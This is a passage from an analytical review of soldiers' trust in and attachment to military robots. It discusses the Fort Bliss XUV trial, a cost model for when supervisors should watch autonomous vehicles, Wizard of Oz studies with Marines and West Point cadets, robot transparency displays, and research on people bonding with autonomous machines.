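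The required 0.95 is lower than the driver's 0.98 because a lost link no longer stops the robot, so software can choose routes somewhat worse than a person would and still deliver as many loads. If jamming cuts the link's chance of holding to 0.70, the driven robot succeeds on 68% of runs, and route choice has to reach 0.69 to match it. This is the argument for modules such as Tencore's AI KIT, which take over when the signal is lost. It doesn't apply to a mission that needs the link anyway. If a person must look at an image of each target, as at Fort Knox, the link's 0.97 stays in the calculation and the software has to choose routes as well as the driver does.

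The hull's 0.99 reliability is also less certain than it looks, because it was measured on routes that people chose. A driver who avoids bogs and takes kerbs slowly will have fewer suspension failures. If the software chooses steeper banks, the same hull will break more often and the independence assumption will fail. The hull's record carries over in full only if the software's routes are about as gentle as the driver's were.

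### Thirteen tank soldiers at Fort Bliss

In September 2008 the U.S. Army had the same soldiers both drive and supervise a robot vehicle in the desert at Fort Bliss, Texas. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues describe the trial in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*. The 13 participants were men aged 20 to 31, all tank crewmen who had trained as drivers. Each sat at a console in the back of a moving, modified Stryker armoured vehicle and controlled the XUV, a smaller four-wheeled vehicle, over about 3.3 kilometres of sandy road and dunes while watching its surroundings on a screen. The soldiers experienced the real faults of the autonomy because it was not simulated by a hidden driver, as it is in some experiments.

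Each soldier completed the course twice in each of three control modes:

- **Teleoperation:** The soldier drove with a joystick, an accelerator and a brake.
- **Autonomy with teleoperation:** The XUV followed a planned route by itself, and the soldier took the joystick when it met something it couldn't handle.
- **Autonomy with a steerable waypoint:** The soldier intervened by swinging a target point, 20 to 60 metres ahead of the vehicle, to one side or the other. The software then worked out how to reach the point.

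The experimenters set out barrels, which the XUV's laser sensor could detect, and traffic cones, which were too short for it to detect. The planned route ran straight through a slalom of cones, so in the autonomous modes a soldier had to step in or the XUV would hit them. Soldiers also had to leave the route to read a sign, then return. About once a minute, they heard a question through their headphones, such as which way the XUV was heading or how long it would take to reach the next area.

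| Average result at Fort Bliss | Teleoperation | Autonomy with teleoperation | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Share of time the software drove | None | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time halted at an obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.78 s | 0.73 s |
| Distance off the ideal line at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |

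Missions took about seven minutes less under teleoperation than in either autonomous mode, and the two autonomous modes did not differ significantly in mission time. Some of the gap arose because the experimenters had put obstacles on the course that the robot could not detect. Alban and colleagues write that the vehicle halted less with the steerable waypoint than under teleoperation, but their figures for obstacles show the reverse.

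The software drove for a little under half of the time, which Alban and colleagues describe as a 45% reduction in the task of driving. The reduction in driving time was smaller because the missions took longer. With teleoperation as the backup, a soldier drove by hand for 53.1% of 1,426 seconds, or about 757 seconds, compared with 1,004 seconds when he drove the whole mission. With autonomy, he therefore drove for about four minutes less, a reduction of roughly a quarter, but the mission took seven minutes longer.

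The soldiers rated teleoperation nine out of ten, the autonomous system seven and the steerable waypoint four. All 13 said they would use both teleoperation and the autonomous system in the field, and the autonomous system would leave them free to look for roadside bombs. Only four would use the steerable waypoint. The conditions favoured teleoperation because the soldiers noticed no delay in the controls, although they had noticed one with a smaller robot in another test. A crew working through jamming might have rated teleoperation lower.

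The best-known remark from the trial, that using the robot meant "fighting the bot", was a complaint about the steerable waypoint, not autonomy in general. The prediction model may explain why this mode annoyed people most. A soldier who swings the point left expects the vehicle to turn left at once, as a tank would. But the software picks its own path to the point and may first go right to clear a bush. Each command therefore leads the soldier to expect the response a driver would get, and the vehicle often does something else. Soldiers had no such exact expectation when the XUV simply followed its route. Alban and colleagues blamed poor understanding of how the waypoint worked, which fits this explanation, but nobody tested the explanation.

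### Obstacles that soldiers would rather cross

Some of the soldiers' criticism concerned how the XUV handled obstacles, rather than the waypoint. They said they often have to drive over obstacles the software would try to avoid, because going round would expose the vehicle. Large obstacles pushed the XUV further off its route, which they feared "may give away its position". They also worried that the vehicle did not treat water as an obstacle.

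These complaints have different causes. Driving into a pond is a mistake by any standard, and better sensors or training data should make it rarer. Going round a bush makes sense for a machine built to avoid damage, but not for a patrol that wants to stay hidden. Even with perfect sensors, the robot would still go round the bush. In Lee and See's terms, this is a problem of purpose. It didn't appear under teleoperation because the operator knew when staying hidden mattered more than avoiding a scratched hull.

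*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on whether a robot can cross a given piece of ground, and finds that most studies assess the ground only from the robot's side. It proposes asking whether the robot and its operator agree about the ground. An operator may refuse ground that the robot rates as passable, or send the robot across ground it has warned about. The soldiers at Fort Bliss raised a version of this problem 18 years earlier, and researchers are still working out how to measure it.

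Alban and colleagues gave the soldiers questionnaires on workload, awareness and ease of use, but did not measure trust. They suggested afterwards that a lack of trust "may be a contributing factor" in the waypoint's poor results, reasoning that the Army had trained these men to keep direct control of a vehicle at all times. Under Gao and Lee's model, skilled drivers may instead have preferred the joystick because they were confident in themselves, while still thinking reasonably well of the software. They rated the autonomous system seven out of ten, which fits this second explanation, but the data don't show which one is right.

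The soldiers had only half a day of training, whereas Alban and colleagues would expect several weeks for a new system. Some became confused when the vehicle did something unexpected. The experimenters also prompted them about which mode to use, so how often they switched modes is poor evidence of how much they would have relied on the robot without prompting.

Off-road autonomy has improved a great deal since. In its autonomous modes, the XUV averaged about eight kilometres an hour over the course, with a soldier doing more than half of the driving. DARPA's RACER vehicles averaged about twice that speed in 2023, and software did nearly all of the driving on the Lava regiment's supply run. The courses differ too much for a strict comparison, but the Fort Bliss mission times don't show how long a current robot would take. Feng and colleagues still describe full autonomy as impractical or undesirable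 in some unknown and complex terrain. The complaint about concealment remains much more relevant than the mission times, because being able to drive faster and further does not make a vehicle choose routes that keep it hidden.

### When a supervisor should watch

A soldier working with an autonomous robot must decide whether to watch it at all, a decision that drivers of teleoperated robots didn't have to make. Watching takes attention away from other work, such as scanning for drones, so it is worthwhile only if the robot is likely enough to choose badly and the soldier is likely enough to notice in time.

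Suppose that the robot has some chance of making a bad choice in each kilometre. If nobody watches, the expected loss per kilometre is that chance multiplied by the loss a bad choice causes. If somebody watches, she catches a share of the bad choices, and the expected loss falls by chance of a bad choice × chance of catching it × loss. She should watch when that saving is greater than what her attention costs. Rearranging gives the threshold:

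watch if chance of a bad choice > attention cost ÷ (chance of catching it × loss)

Suppose the attention spent on one kilometre counts as 1 unit, the supervisor has a 0.5 chance of catching a bad choice in time, and the robot and its load are worth 200 units. Watching is then worthwhile when the robot's error rate is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 1% per kilometre. She should watch in a flooded field where the robot errs once in 20 kilometres (5%), but do something else on a gravel road where it errs once in 500 (0.2%).

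A supervisor has to convert a success rate into a rate of bad choices per kilometre before comparing it with this threshold. If the robot chooses its route successfully on 95% of ten-kilometre runs, the chance of a bad choice is about 0.5% per kilometre, and she can look away. The same success rate on one-kilometre runs means a 5% chance per kilometre, so she should keep watching.

The threshold also depends on the mission. If the robot is carrying a wounded soldier and the loss is 2,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a stretch of road that needed no supervision on an earlier mission now needs it. Webb and Hunt similarly write that the trust a team requires depends on the situation, and that people can lower the requirement by temporarily taking more control of the robot.

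When a supervisor is less likely to catch mistakes, watching the robot is worthwhile only if it errs more often. If the video is so bad that she would spot only one bad choice in ten, the threshold rises to 5%, and watching a robot that errs on 3% of kilometres wastes her time. That doesn't make the robot any safer, and she would do better to drive it by hand or keep it at base.

### Overtrust and undertrust

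Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. They call the opposite distrust, though undertrust is a clearer name because a soldier may trust the robot a fair amount and still trust it too little. These errors affect what a supervisor does when they put her estimate on the wrong side of the 1% threshold. If she puts the chance of a bad choice below 1% when it is really above, she overtrusts the robot and leaves it alone when she should watch it. If she puts the chance above 1% when it is really below, she undertrusts the robot and watches it unnecessarily. If she believes the chance is 0.2% and it is really 0.6%, her estimate is wrong, but she is still right to leave the robot alone.

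Lee and See give examples from outside the military of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. The grounding prompted an official investigation, while the waste in the mills was easier to overlook. A military unit is likewise likely to notice too much trust more readily than too little, because a robot that ends up in a ravine requires an explanation, while an operator can needlessly watch a screen all night without anyone asking why.

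In the prediction model, overtrust and undertrust can also persist because the supervisor stops seeing the events that would correct them. A supervisor who stops watching sees only whether the robot arrives, so she misses bad choices that happened to end well. One who takes over at the first sign of hesitation never finds out whether the robot would have recovered on its own.

### Experiments on stepping in

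In a recent experiment on supervising a robot, inexperienced people took over early. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. The researchers used software and maps from an Australian team's entry in a DARPA underground robotics contest. In each run the robot got into trouble, for example by jamming itself in a narrow tunnel or failing to climb a slope. Participants could intervene once, by placing waypoints for the robot to follow. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The researchers later ran the simulation forward to find out what each intervention would have achieved.

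The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with some robotics background and the five experienced users, who waited until closer to when the robot was actually stuck. The novices' interventions did not significantly improve the robot's performance compared with leaving it alone, and in one of the four tunnel systems the robot did better without help.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the later interventions to familiarity with the robot's behaviour, which let people give it time to recover. That can't be the whole explanation, because the middle group was new to this simulator and still waited longer than the novices. General experience of how robots pause and retry may make people somewhat more patient. If so, soldiers who have driven robots could have an early advantage as supervisors, even though their driving record is not evidence of how well the software works.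 The Fort Bliss trial gives reason for doubt, since its soldiers were expert drivers and still found the vehicle's behaviour confusing. The tunnel experiment can't settle the question, because its participants were research staff and doctoral students sitting safely at a desk, only five were experienced, and they were limited to one intervention per run, unlike in any real mission.

The novices' results also reveal a flaw in the rule for watching, which assumes that intervening never does harm. If needless interventions add another unit of loss per kilometre on average, the threshold in the example doubles to 2%. An anxious supervisor should then watch less than a calm one, or at least wait longer before intervening.

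Later researchers have recorded the behaviour left unclear at Fort Bliss. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) logged how often people switched between levels of autonomy and what share of the time they drove manually, and separately asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7. With both kinds of data, an army could find out whether a soldier who keeps taking over distrusts the robot or just likes driving.

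Jiang and colleagues also recommend that robots ask for help, in addition to letting people step in when they choose. The supervisor could then work on something else until the robot called, instead of watching it. But a robot can call only about problems that its software detects. It could report that it was stuck in a tunnel, for example. The XUV at Fort Bliss, however, would have detected no problem when it drove round a bush and into view, because the route was a good one by its software's criteria.

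## Trials in which soldiers believed the robot was acting by itself

The XUV at Fort Bliss steered itself, often badly, so the soldiers' views of autonomy were mixed up with their views of one vehicle's driving. To study attitudes to autonomy separately, researchers often use Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person drives the robot while the participants believe it is acting by itself.

### What a hidden driver changes

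In such a study, the researchers falsely tell participants that software controls the robot, and give them some way to instruct it, such as speech. A colleague follows what the participants do, decides how an autonomous robot would plausibly respond, and drives the robot by remote control. This lets the researchers keep the robot's behaviour much the same for everyone and study abilities that engineers haven't built yet.

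In the cleanest version of such a trial, two groups would work with the same robot and the same driver. The researchers would tell one group about the driver and let the other believe that software was controlling the robot. Apart from chance, any difference in trust would come from that belief. Without the group that knows about the driver, a study can show how people treat a robot they think is autonomous, but not whether they would have treated one they knew was teleoperated differently.

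In Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person drives a robot that soldiers believe is autonomous, so the robot makes human mistakes. The driver may mishear an order or clip a door frame because the camera sits low. Unlike an autonomous robot, which might mistake a pond for flat ground, the driver is unlikely to steer into one, and very unlikely to do it again ten minutes later. If trust works as a running prediction, believing the robot is autonomous can change what a soldier expects at first, but the soldier then revises that expectation by watching a human's driving. These studies are therefore better evidence about first impressions than about how trust in a real autonomous robot would develop over weeks.

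The driver also understands the mission. If a soldier asks for a look behind a parked vehicle, the driver will probably choose an approach that keeps the robot out of sight. Participants in these studies work with a robot guided by a person's understanding of their priorities, which the XUV lacked.

### Forty Marines and a bomb-disposal robot

Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *This is my robot*, tested 40 infantry Marines, ranked from lance corporal to sergeant, at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. The robot was small enough for one person to carry. According to the U.S. Marines' article *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (2020), its makers intended it for soldiers, combat engineers and bomb-disposal technicians, and bomb-disposal Marines provided the robots for the trial. The article describes an "autonomous robot", but a researcher was driving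 it.

Each Marine first played a video game in which they steered a virtual copy of the robot. The researchers told 19 of them that their play was training the robot's software. They told the other 21 that they were learning what an off-the-shelf robot could do, and that its code came from a leading Silicon Valley firm. Everyone then chose whether to drive the real robot or let it work autonomously. The choice was not real, because the researchers told those who wanted to drive that the remote control had a fault.

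To make the training story convincing, one of the researchers studied each Marine's habits in the game and imitated them when driving the real robot. The researchers also pretended to transfer the game data to the robot. For the off-the-shelf group, the driver followed the same script every time.

The robot then scouted a courtyard and cleared a building while the Marine sat nearby counting blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's coordination work. A second screen showed the robot's camera view, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how often the Marine looked at it. Yurkovich and colleagues interpreted fewer glances as a sign of more trust.

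| Result | Believed they had trained the robot | Told it was off the shelf | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomy over driving | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | .167 |
| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 | .82 |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 | .75 |

If the training story had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap in choices at least this large, in the direction the researchers expected, about one time in six. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in 20. The result would have just met that standard if two more Marines in the training group had picked autonomy.

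A rough calculation from the same figures suggests the true gap could be anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of the off-the-shelf robot to 51 points in favour of the trained one. The results are therefore consistent with both a strong preference for the robot they had trained and no preference. The researchers would have needed more than 70 Marines in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, but bad weather ended the trial early, with about 20 in each.

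The published test of the trust scores implies that the true difference lies between about 0.7 points lower and 0.3 points higher for Marines who thought they had trained the robot. This belief is therefore unlikely to increase trust by much, at least after one session. The glance counts don't support a similar conclusion, because they varied so much between Marines (the standard deviations were 37 and 27) that a difference of ten glances could easily have gone undetected.

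The training group spent 28% longer on the game, which was the one statistically significant difference. Yurkovich and colleagues use this and the gap in choices to suggest that Marines may prefer a robot they have trained. But the extra time may only mean that people play more carefully when they think software is copying them.

The Marines chose before they saw the real robot do anything, so their choice reflects what they expected based on the game and the cover story. Across both groups, 21 chose autonomy and 19 asked to drive. Those who asked to drive gave slightly lower trust scores afterwards, 4.69 against 5.04, but this difference was not significant either. Yurkovich and colleagues suggest that the story about a faulty remote control may have lowered these Marines' trust, or that they had trusted the robot less from the start.

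Because the experiment had no group that knew a person was driving the robot, it doesn't show how believing the robot was autonomous affected trust. It compared two accounts of where the software came from. The Marines also had little to lose if the robot failed. Yurkovich and colleagues relied on the Marines' wish to do well, and recommend making participants more vulnerable in a later experiment.

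### Spot at West Point

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point worked with a supposedly autonomous robot during an exercise that counted towards their grades. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe the study for the academy's Modern War Institute. The study involved 357 cadets, almost all aged 19 to 21, and Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. About three in four had never used a robot in military training, and they tended to see robots as tools more than as teammates.

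Spot can walk between waypoints by itself, but a researcher drove it so that its behaviour would be reliable and similar for all participants. Cadets gave it orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree, and the researcher steered it as if it had understood. The research team had only a couple of minutes to introduce the robot, and they avoided suggesting how to use it because they wanted to see what the cadets would decide. One cadet recalled thinking, "I don't know what to do with this asset."

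Some cadets carried out a quick raid on a group of buildings, with Spot waiting for them near the objective. Some platoons left it out of their plans and others kept it in reserve, but many sent it ahead to look for the enemy. It climbed stairs, searched rooms, and in one case passed through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a simulated casualty. Most cadets on the raid did not trust Spot enough to use it until near the end. Those who did trust it began to direct it "almost like another person".

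Other cadets had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long walk through dense woods. Several were enthusiastic at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. They stopped using the robot when they found that it was loud enough to warn the enemy, slower than they were, and poor at crossing the undergrowth.

The robot, the style of control and the short introduction were the same in both missions, so a general attitude to autonomy can't explain the different results. How well Spot suited each task is a better explanation. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the cadets on the raid didn't have to walk for an hour at Spot's pace before it could be useful. Segars and Rovira also don't say how many platoons used Spot or dropped it, so "many" could mean a modest majority or much less.

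Most of the complaints in the woods were about Spot's body, such as its motors, which would have been just as loud if everyone had known that a person was driving the robot. One cadet did complain about its behavior, calling it "a skittish dog" and wishing it would charge through obstacles like a Rottweiler. The operators put safety first and kept Spot at least six feet from everybody, and it also had automatic collision avoidance. The cadet may have mistaken a researcher's caution for the robot's own.

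The operator driving Spot followed the squad through the exercise with a tablet and was not well hidden. Cadets who noticed may have treated Spot as a robot with a human handler, regardless of what they had heard about its autonomy.

The research team surveyed 55 cadets who had used Spot or been in a squad that had it, and asked them to rate the robot's qualities and their trust in it, with trust rated from 0% to 100%. The team reported the correlation between each quality's rating and trust, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

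| Quality of the robot | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | .50 | < .001 |
| Perceived intelligence | .36 | .007 |
| Perceived safety | .32 | .016 |
| Seeming alive | .12 | .39 |
| Seeming human | −.08 | .54 |

The researchers' summary lists seeming alive among the qualities linked to trust, but their figures show no reliable link. With 55 people, the true correlation behind the .50 could be anywhere from about .27 to .68, and the one behind the .36 from about .10 to .57, so it would be unsafe to conclude that likability matters more than intelligence. The cadets also answered after the exercise, so a squad that had done well with Spot may have rated it highly on everything.

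*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), another analysis from the project, reports that cadets who trusted the robot's operator more also trusted and relied on Spot more, thought better of it, and were more willing to use it again. It suggests that armies could build confidence in a robot by building confidence in its operator. The correlation can't establish this, since a good performance by Spot would make both robot and operator look better, but it does show that the cadets' trust was not purely a judgement about a machine.

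### A robot that displays its reasons

One way to help soldiers understand why an autonomous robot turned left is to have it display its reasons. The U.S. Army tested this with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its software weighs competing aims, such as finishing the mission and saving resources, then picks an action, such as going around an obstacle or seeking cover. Participants watched a simulation, so they didn't have to walk beside the robot or depend on it.

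The researchers designed the screen around three levels of information. The first shows the robot's state, goals and plans. The second adds the reasons for those plans, and the third adds the robot's predictions and how uncertain they are.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave three groups of 15 college students different versions of the screen. The first group saw coloured icons for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception. The second also saw zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground might affect the robot. The third saw the zones too, with marks for uncertainty and icons for the robot's projected remaining resources at the end.

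In a later experiment, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen had 60 people use four versions of the screen while also watching for threats (*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, 2017). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the detailed results.

| Information on the screen | Change in trust score (out of 77), Boyce and colleagues | Trust in Selkowitz and colleagues |
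|---|---|---|
| State and plans | −1.9 | Lower than with predictions |
| Reasons added | +3.5 | Lower than with predictions |
| Predictions added | Not tested separately | Highest |
| Uncertainty added | −1.4 (with predictions) | Slightly below the highest, not significantly |

The two experiments gave different results on whether showing the robot's predictions increases trust. Boyce and colleagues found that trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, while Selkowitz and colleagues found the most trust when the screen included both. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from more people, each of whom saw every version, so differences between individuals matter less. Boyce and colleagues' third group also started with the highest trust, so its trust had less room to rise. None of its 15 members chose the predicted icons when asked which parts of the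 screen they had found useful. Boyce and colleagues say their results are better treated as a pilot study.

In Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, predictions also helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its state, without measurably increasing their workload. The choice of screen had a moderate effect on trust, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in ratings (η² = .097).

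The last experiment in the project added robot mistakes. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people watch simulated squads on a training course, with either a reliable robot or an unreliable one. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the unreliable robot sometimes misread events and responded wrongly. The researchers also varied how much reasoning the robot displayed.

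Mistakes lowered people's trust whichever display they saw. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that people who had seen an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no more errors. The ratings recovered slowly, but people stayed less confident in their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the trials. More detailed reasoning raised trust only in how the robot collected or filtered information.

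An error probably matters more than an explanation because it is direct evidence of what the robot does. A screen can show a sensible reason for turning left, but that reason doesn't make the turn safer if it takes the robot into a minefield. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, similarly found that the outcome affected trust consistently across levels of transparency, so transparency didn't soften the effect of failure.

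The participants may have been right to regain trust slowly. A robot that misreads one event in ten will still read five in a row correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so a few correct readings after an error are weak evidence that the robot has improved.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. In every trial, the robot displayed its action, the reasons for it and the expected outcome. The fuller version only added the underlying logic, so Wright and colleagues never tested a robot that gave no explanation. The soldiers' correct responses also made each error easy to recognise. A squad in real woods would have no correct responses to check the robot against, and might learn from the screen that the robot had mistaken a trench for a road.

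A display may be most useful for exposing a mismatch between a person's priorities and a robot's before it causes harm. The 2018 paper describes a person who sees which constraints a machine is considering and tells it to ignore one that doesn't matter. A soldier at Fort Bliss with such a display might have seen that the XUV was going round the bush to protect its hull, and told it to drive straight over. When the paper appeared, the simulated robot did not yet have controls for changing its priorities.

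The Autonomous Squad Member could display its priorities because its software had explicit ones. A neural network that has learned to drive from recordings has no list of aims to display. Engineers can build a second program to generate a plausible reason for each turn, but if that reason isn't what caused the turn, it could raise trust without improving calibration. Display experiments can't detect this problem if the robot makes no mistakes, because more trust in such a robot is always justified.

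### The same machine without a known driver

Neither the Marine trial nor the West Point study measured the effect of believing the robot was autonomous, because neither had a comparison group that worked with the same robot and knew a person was driving it. Adding that group would be fairly cheap, since the Marine trial's script for the off-the-shelf robot could be used for both groups with only the cover story changed. Researchers would still need many more than 40 people to detect a modest difference.

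The trials show, at most, that soldiers who believe a robot is autonomous don't all react to it the same way. Infantrymen split almost evenly over whether to use the robot, and cadets who were given the same introduction ended up with opposite opinions. The older lesson that trust depends on the hardware also still applies when soldiers believe the robot is autonomous. A noisy robot annoyed the cadets for reasons that would also have annoyed a bomb technician.

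The cadets' reliance on Spot differed from what bomb technicians described, but autonomy may not be the cause. The technicians sent out robots they distrusted because the alternative was to send a person. The cadets in the woods could stop using a robot they distrusted, because nobody could die in the exercise and Spot was doing little that they couldn't do themselves. A platoon facing a real minefield might keep using a slow, loud robot whether or not the soldiers believed a person was driving it.

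Believing that the robot acts by itself may matter most to the person who used to drive it. Squad members who never held the controls have always had to predict what the robot would do without controlling it. At West Point, a cadet gave an order in words and somebody else moved the robot, much as a bomb-disposal team leader tells an operator where to send it. To such people, the movement looks the same whether software or a colleague controls it, but they may have trusted the teleoperated robot partly because they trusted the colleague. If nobody is driving, they need another reason to trust the robot.

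## How attachment changes when nobody is driving

An operator who hands the driving over to software may stop feeling that the robot is part of her, which could weaken her bond with it. But as she watches it find its own way, she may also start to see it as a creature with its own character, and that could strengthen the bond.

Bomb technicians grew fond of teleoperated robots for several reasons, and autonomy affects each one differently. Autonomy removes the driving that made a robot feel like an extension of the operator's hands, but it adds movement that nobody commanded, which can make a machine seem alive. Gratitude for saved lives and the ease of getting a replacement depend more on how an army uses the robot than on who steers it.

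### A bond that was partly with oneself

A robotic vacuum cleaner that wanders round the house can seem like an agent, something that acts for itself. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, contrasts this with the iRobot Create, a similar machine that a person can drive. In the moment, the Create may feel like part of the driver, though drivers know on reflection that it isn't.

Victoria Groom, Leila Takayama and two colleagues tested this kind of self-extension in *I am my robot* (2009). The experiment is also the first study in Groom's Stanford dissertation, *Self extension into robots* (2010). Fifty-six people each built a small Lego robot, either a humanoid or a car, and then operated either that robot or an identical one. Groom wanted to know how far people's idea of the robot overlapped with their idea of themselves. People who operated the robot they had built extended themselves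 further into it, and felt better about it, than people who operated an identical one. People also extended themselves further into the car than into the humanoid.

Everyone in that experiment operated a robot, so it can't show what happens when nobody does. But building the robot before driving it still affected the bond. A crew that charges, cleans and repairs a wingman might keep some of its sense of ownership when software does all the steering. Most wingmen also look more like cars than people, and a car-like shape favoured self-extension in Groom's results.

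Groom's other study, of 96 people, compared autonomous and teleoperated robots. It also varied whether people saw the robot directly or through a medium, and whether it was an actual robot or an artificial one. People extended themselves further into the autonomous robots and rated them more highly, even though many features of remote control predict self-extension.

If the groups were equal in size, 48 people had each kind of robot, and the difference would have had to be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The effect was therefore probably not trivial in that sample. But several conditions interacted, so the effect may have been strong in some and absent in others.

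One possible explanation is that overlap partly measures liking. In both studies, whatever increased self-extension also improved people's opinion of the robot. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so someone who comes to like a robot may describe it and themselves in similar terms, whether or not it feels like a limb. An operator who says "I can't reach" when the robot's arm is too short is speaking as if the arm were their own, which is different from liking the robot.

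Groom also compared different people, none of whom had driven a robot for months and then given up the controls, as an EOD operator would. That operator would lose the constant link between her hand and the robot's tracks, and without it the robot would probably stop feeling like a limb. She may still feel that the robot represents her. Carpenter told the Center for the Study of the Drone that operators could feel they had personally failed when a robot was unsuccessful, even when they weren't at fault. A supervisor who picked the destination could feel the same, much as a handler can be embarrassed when a dog doesn't come.

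People can see a robot as a separate character even while driving it. Banks, Harper and Bowman studied people remotely controlling a robotic arm and found support for a questionnaire that treats relational closeness and "anthropomorphic autonomy" (roughly, the impression that the machine has a life of its own) as distinct parts of the experience. An operator who becomes a supervisor may already have had some of both feelings. If so, making the robot autonomous changes the balance between them.

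### Movement that nobody commanded

In 1944, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers made up stories about the shapes and described their personalities. *When robots appear to have a mind*, by van der Woerdt and Haselager, cites later research suggesting that people attribute mental states especially to things that behave unpredictably or look like potential company. A tracked cargo robot doesn't look like company, but its turns can be hard to predict.

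Van der Woerdt and Haselager varied a robot's behaviour while keeping its appearance the same. Sixty-three people watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. Some saw failures that looked like a lack of ability, such as dropping a toy giraffe before reaching the box. Others saw what looked like a lack of effort, such as picking up the giraffe properly and then throwing it away. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the robot's agency at 2.12 when it seemed unable and 2.80 when it seemed unwilling.

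That gap is nearly one standard deviation. In a random pair with one viewer from each group, the viewer who saw the giraffe thrown would give the higher rating about three times in four. However, even 2.80 is below the middle of the scale, and people can see agency in a robot without growing fond of it. The result suggests that a wingman that swerves around a bush for no visible reason will seem more like an agent than one that gets stuck in mud.

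Household robots are better evidence about fondness, because people live with them for months without driving them. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, interviewed 30 people who had owned a Roomba vacuum cleaner for ten months on average. Eighteen felt that their Roomba had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics. Most of the owners noticed its random movement, which comes from an algorithm meant to cover the whole floor. Hitting the same wall or getting stuck on certain furniture became part of its personality. One man described one of his Roombas as "crazy" and the other as "refined", though he knew they ran the same or similar software.

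Sung and colleagues recruited from an online forum and looked for people who had already expressed strong ties to their robots, so the figure of 18 out of 30 doesn't measure how common such feelings are. The interviews do establish that people can grow attached to a plain disc that steers itself, so attachment doesn't depend on driving the robot.

Some engineers had a milder version of the same impression of the XUV, the kind of vehicle that soldiers later tested at Fort Bliss. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* quotes Mark Del Giorno, whose company built it, as saying that "you start to associate personalities with each of them". He attributed the personalities to things like slightly loose steering, and thought he was too close to the code to see the vehicles as people. Loose steering would also make a teleoperated robot seem to have a personality, so his remark is weaker evidence about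 autonomy than the Roomba interviews. Knowing the code may have weakened the impression for him, but the Roomba owner knew about the software and still saw two characters.

Scheutz argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* that even very limited autonomy prompts people to see some agency in a robot. They may then form an attachment that the robot can't return and that somebody else can exploit, for example by hacking the robot to influence its owner. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* similarly proposes that autonomy and a physical body will lead people to view robots differently from computers or cars. Both claims are arguments rather than measured results. A technician's bond with a TALON was just as one-sided, but autonomy may make that easier to forget.

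A direct test would vary who controls the robot, keep its body and task the same, and measure attachment. Arévalo Arboleda, Fischedick and colleagues (2024) used much of this design in *An exploratory study on the impact of varying levels of robot control*. They divided 45 people evenly between teleoperation, shared control and no control of a telepresence robot, which lets a person join a conversation from elsewhere. But they studied the sense of presence, not attachment.

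### The colonel who stopped a mine-clearing test

Garreau's 2007 article, which told the story of Scooby-Doo, also described a test at the Army's proving ground in Yuma, Arizona. Mark Tilden, a robot builder at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had made a machine about five feet long, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by stepping on them. Each blast blew off a leg, and the robot got up and continued on those it had left. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the colonel in charge ordered a stop to the test, which he called inhumane.

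Garreau describes the robot as autonomous, and an older interview with Tilden supports this. Arthur (1996) interviewed him for *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army* while Tilden was negotiating a contract to clear unexploded munitions from an Army testing range. Tilden wanted cheap machines that would find mines and blow them up "without human control". He built them with at most 24 transistors and gave them simple aims, such as seeking bright light to power their solar cells. He said that above about eight transistors, a machine's exact behaviour became unpredictable, though its goals stayed the same. Arthur doesn't report the test at Yuma but mentions a planned walking machine for clearing mines.

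The robot therefore almost certainly moved by itself, unlike the robots in the bomb technicians' stories. In Garreau's account, the colonel had not driven it, and it had not saved his life or served with him for months. The impression of a struggling animal can explain his reaction more easily than self-extension or gratitude can.

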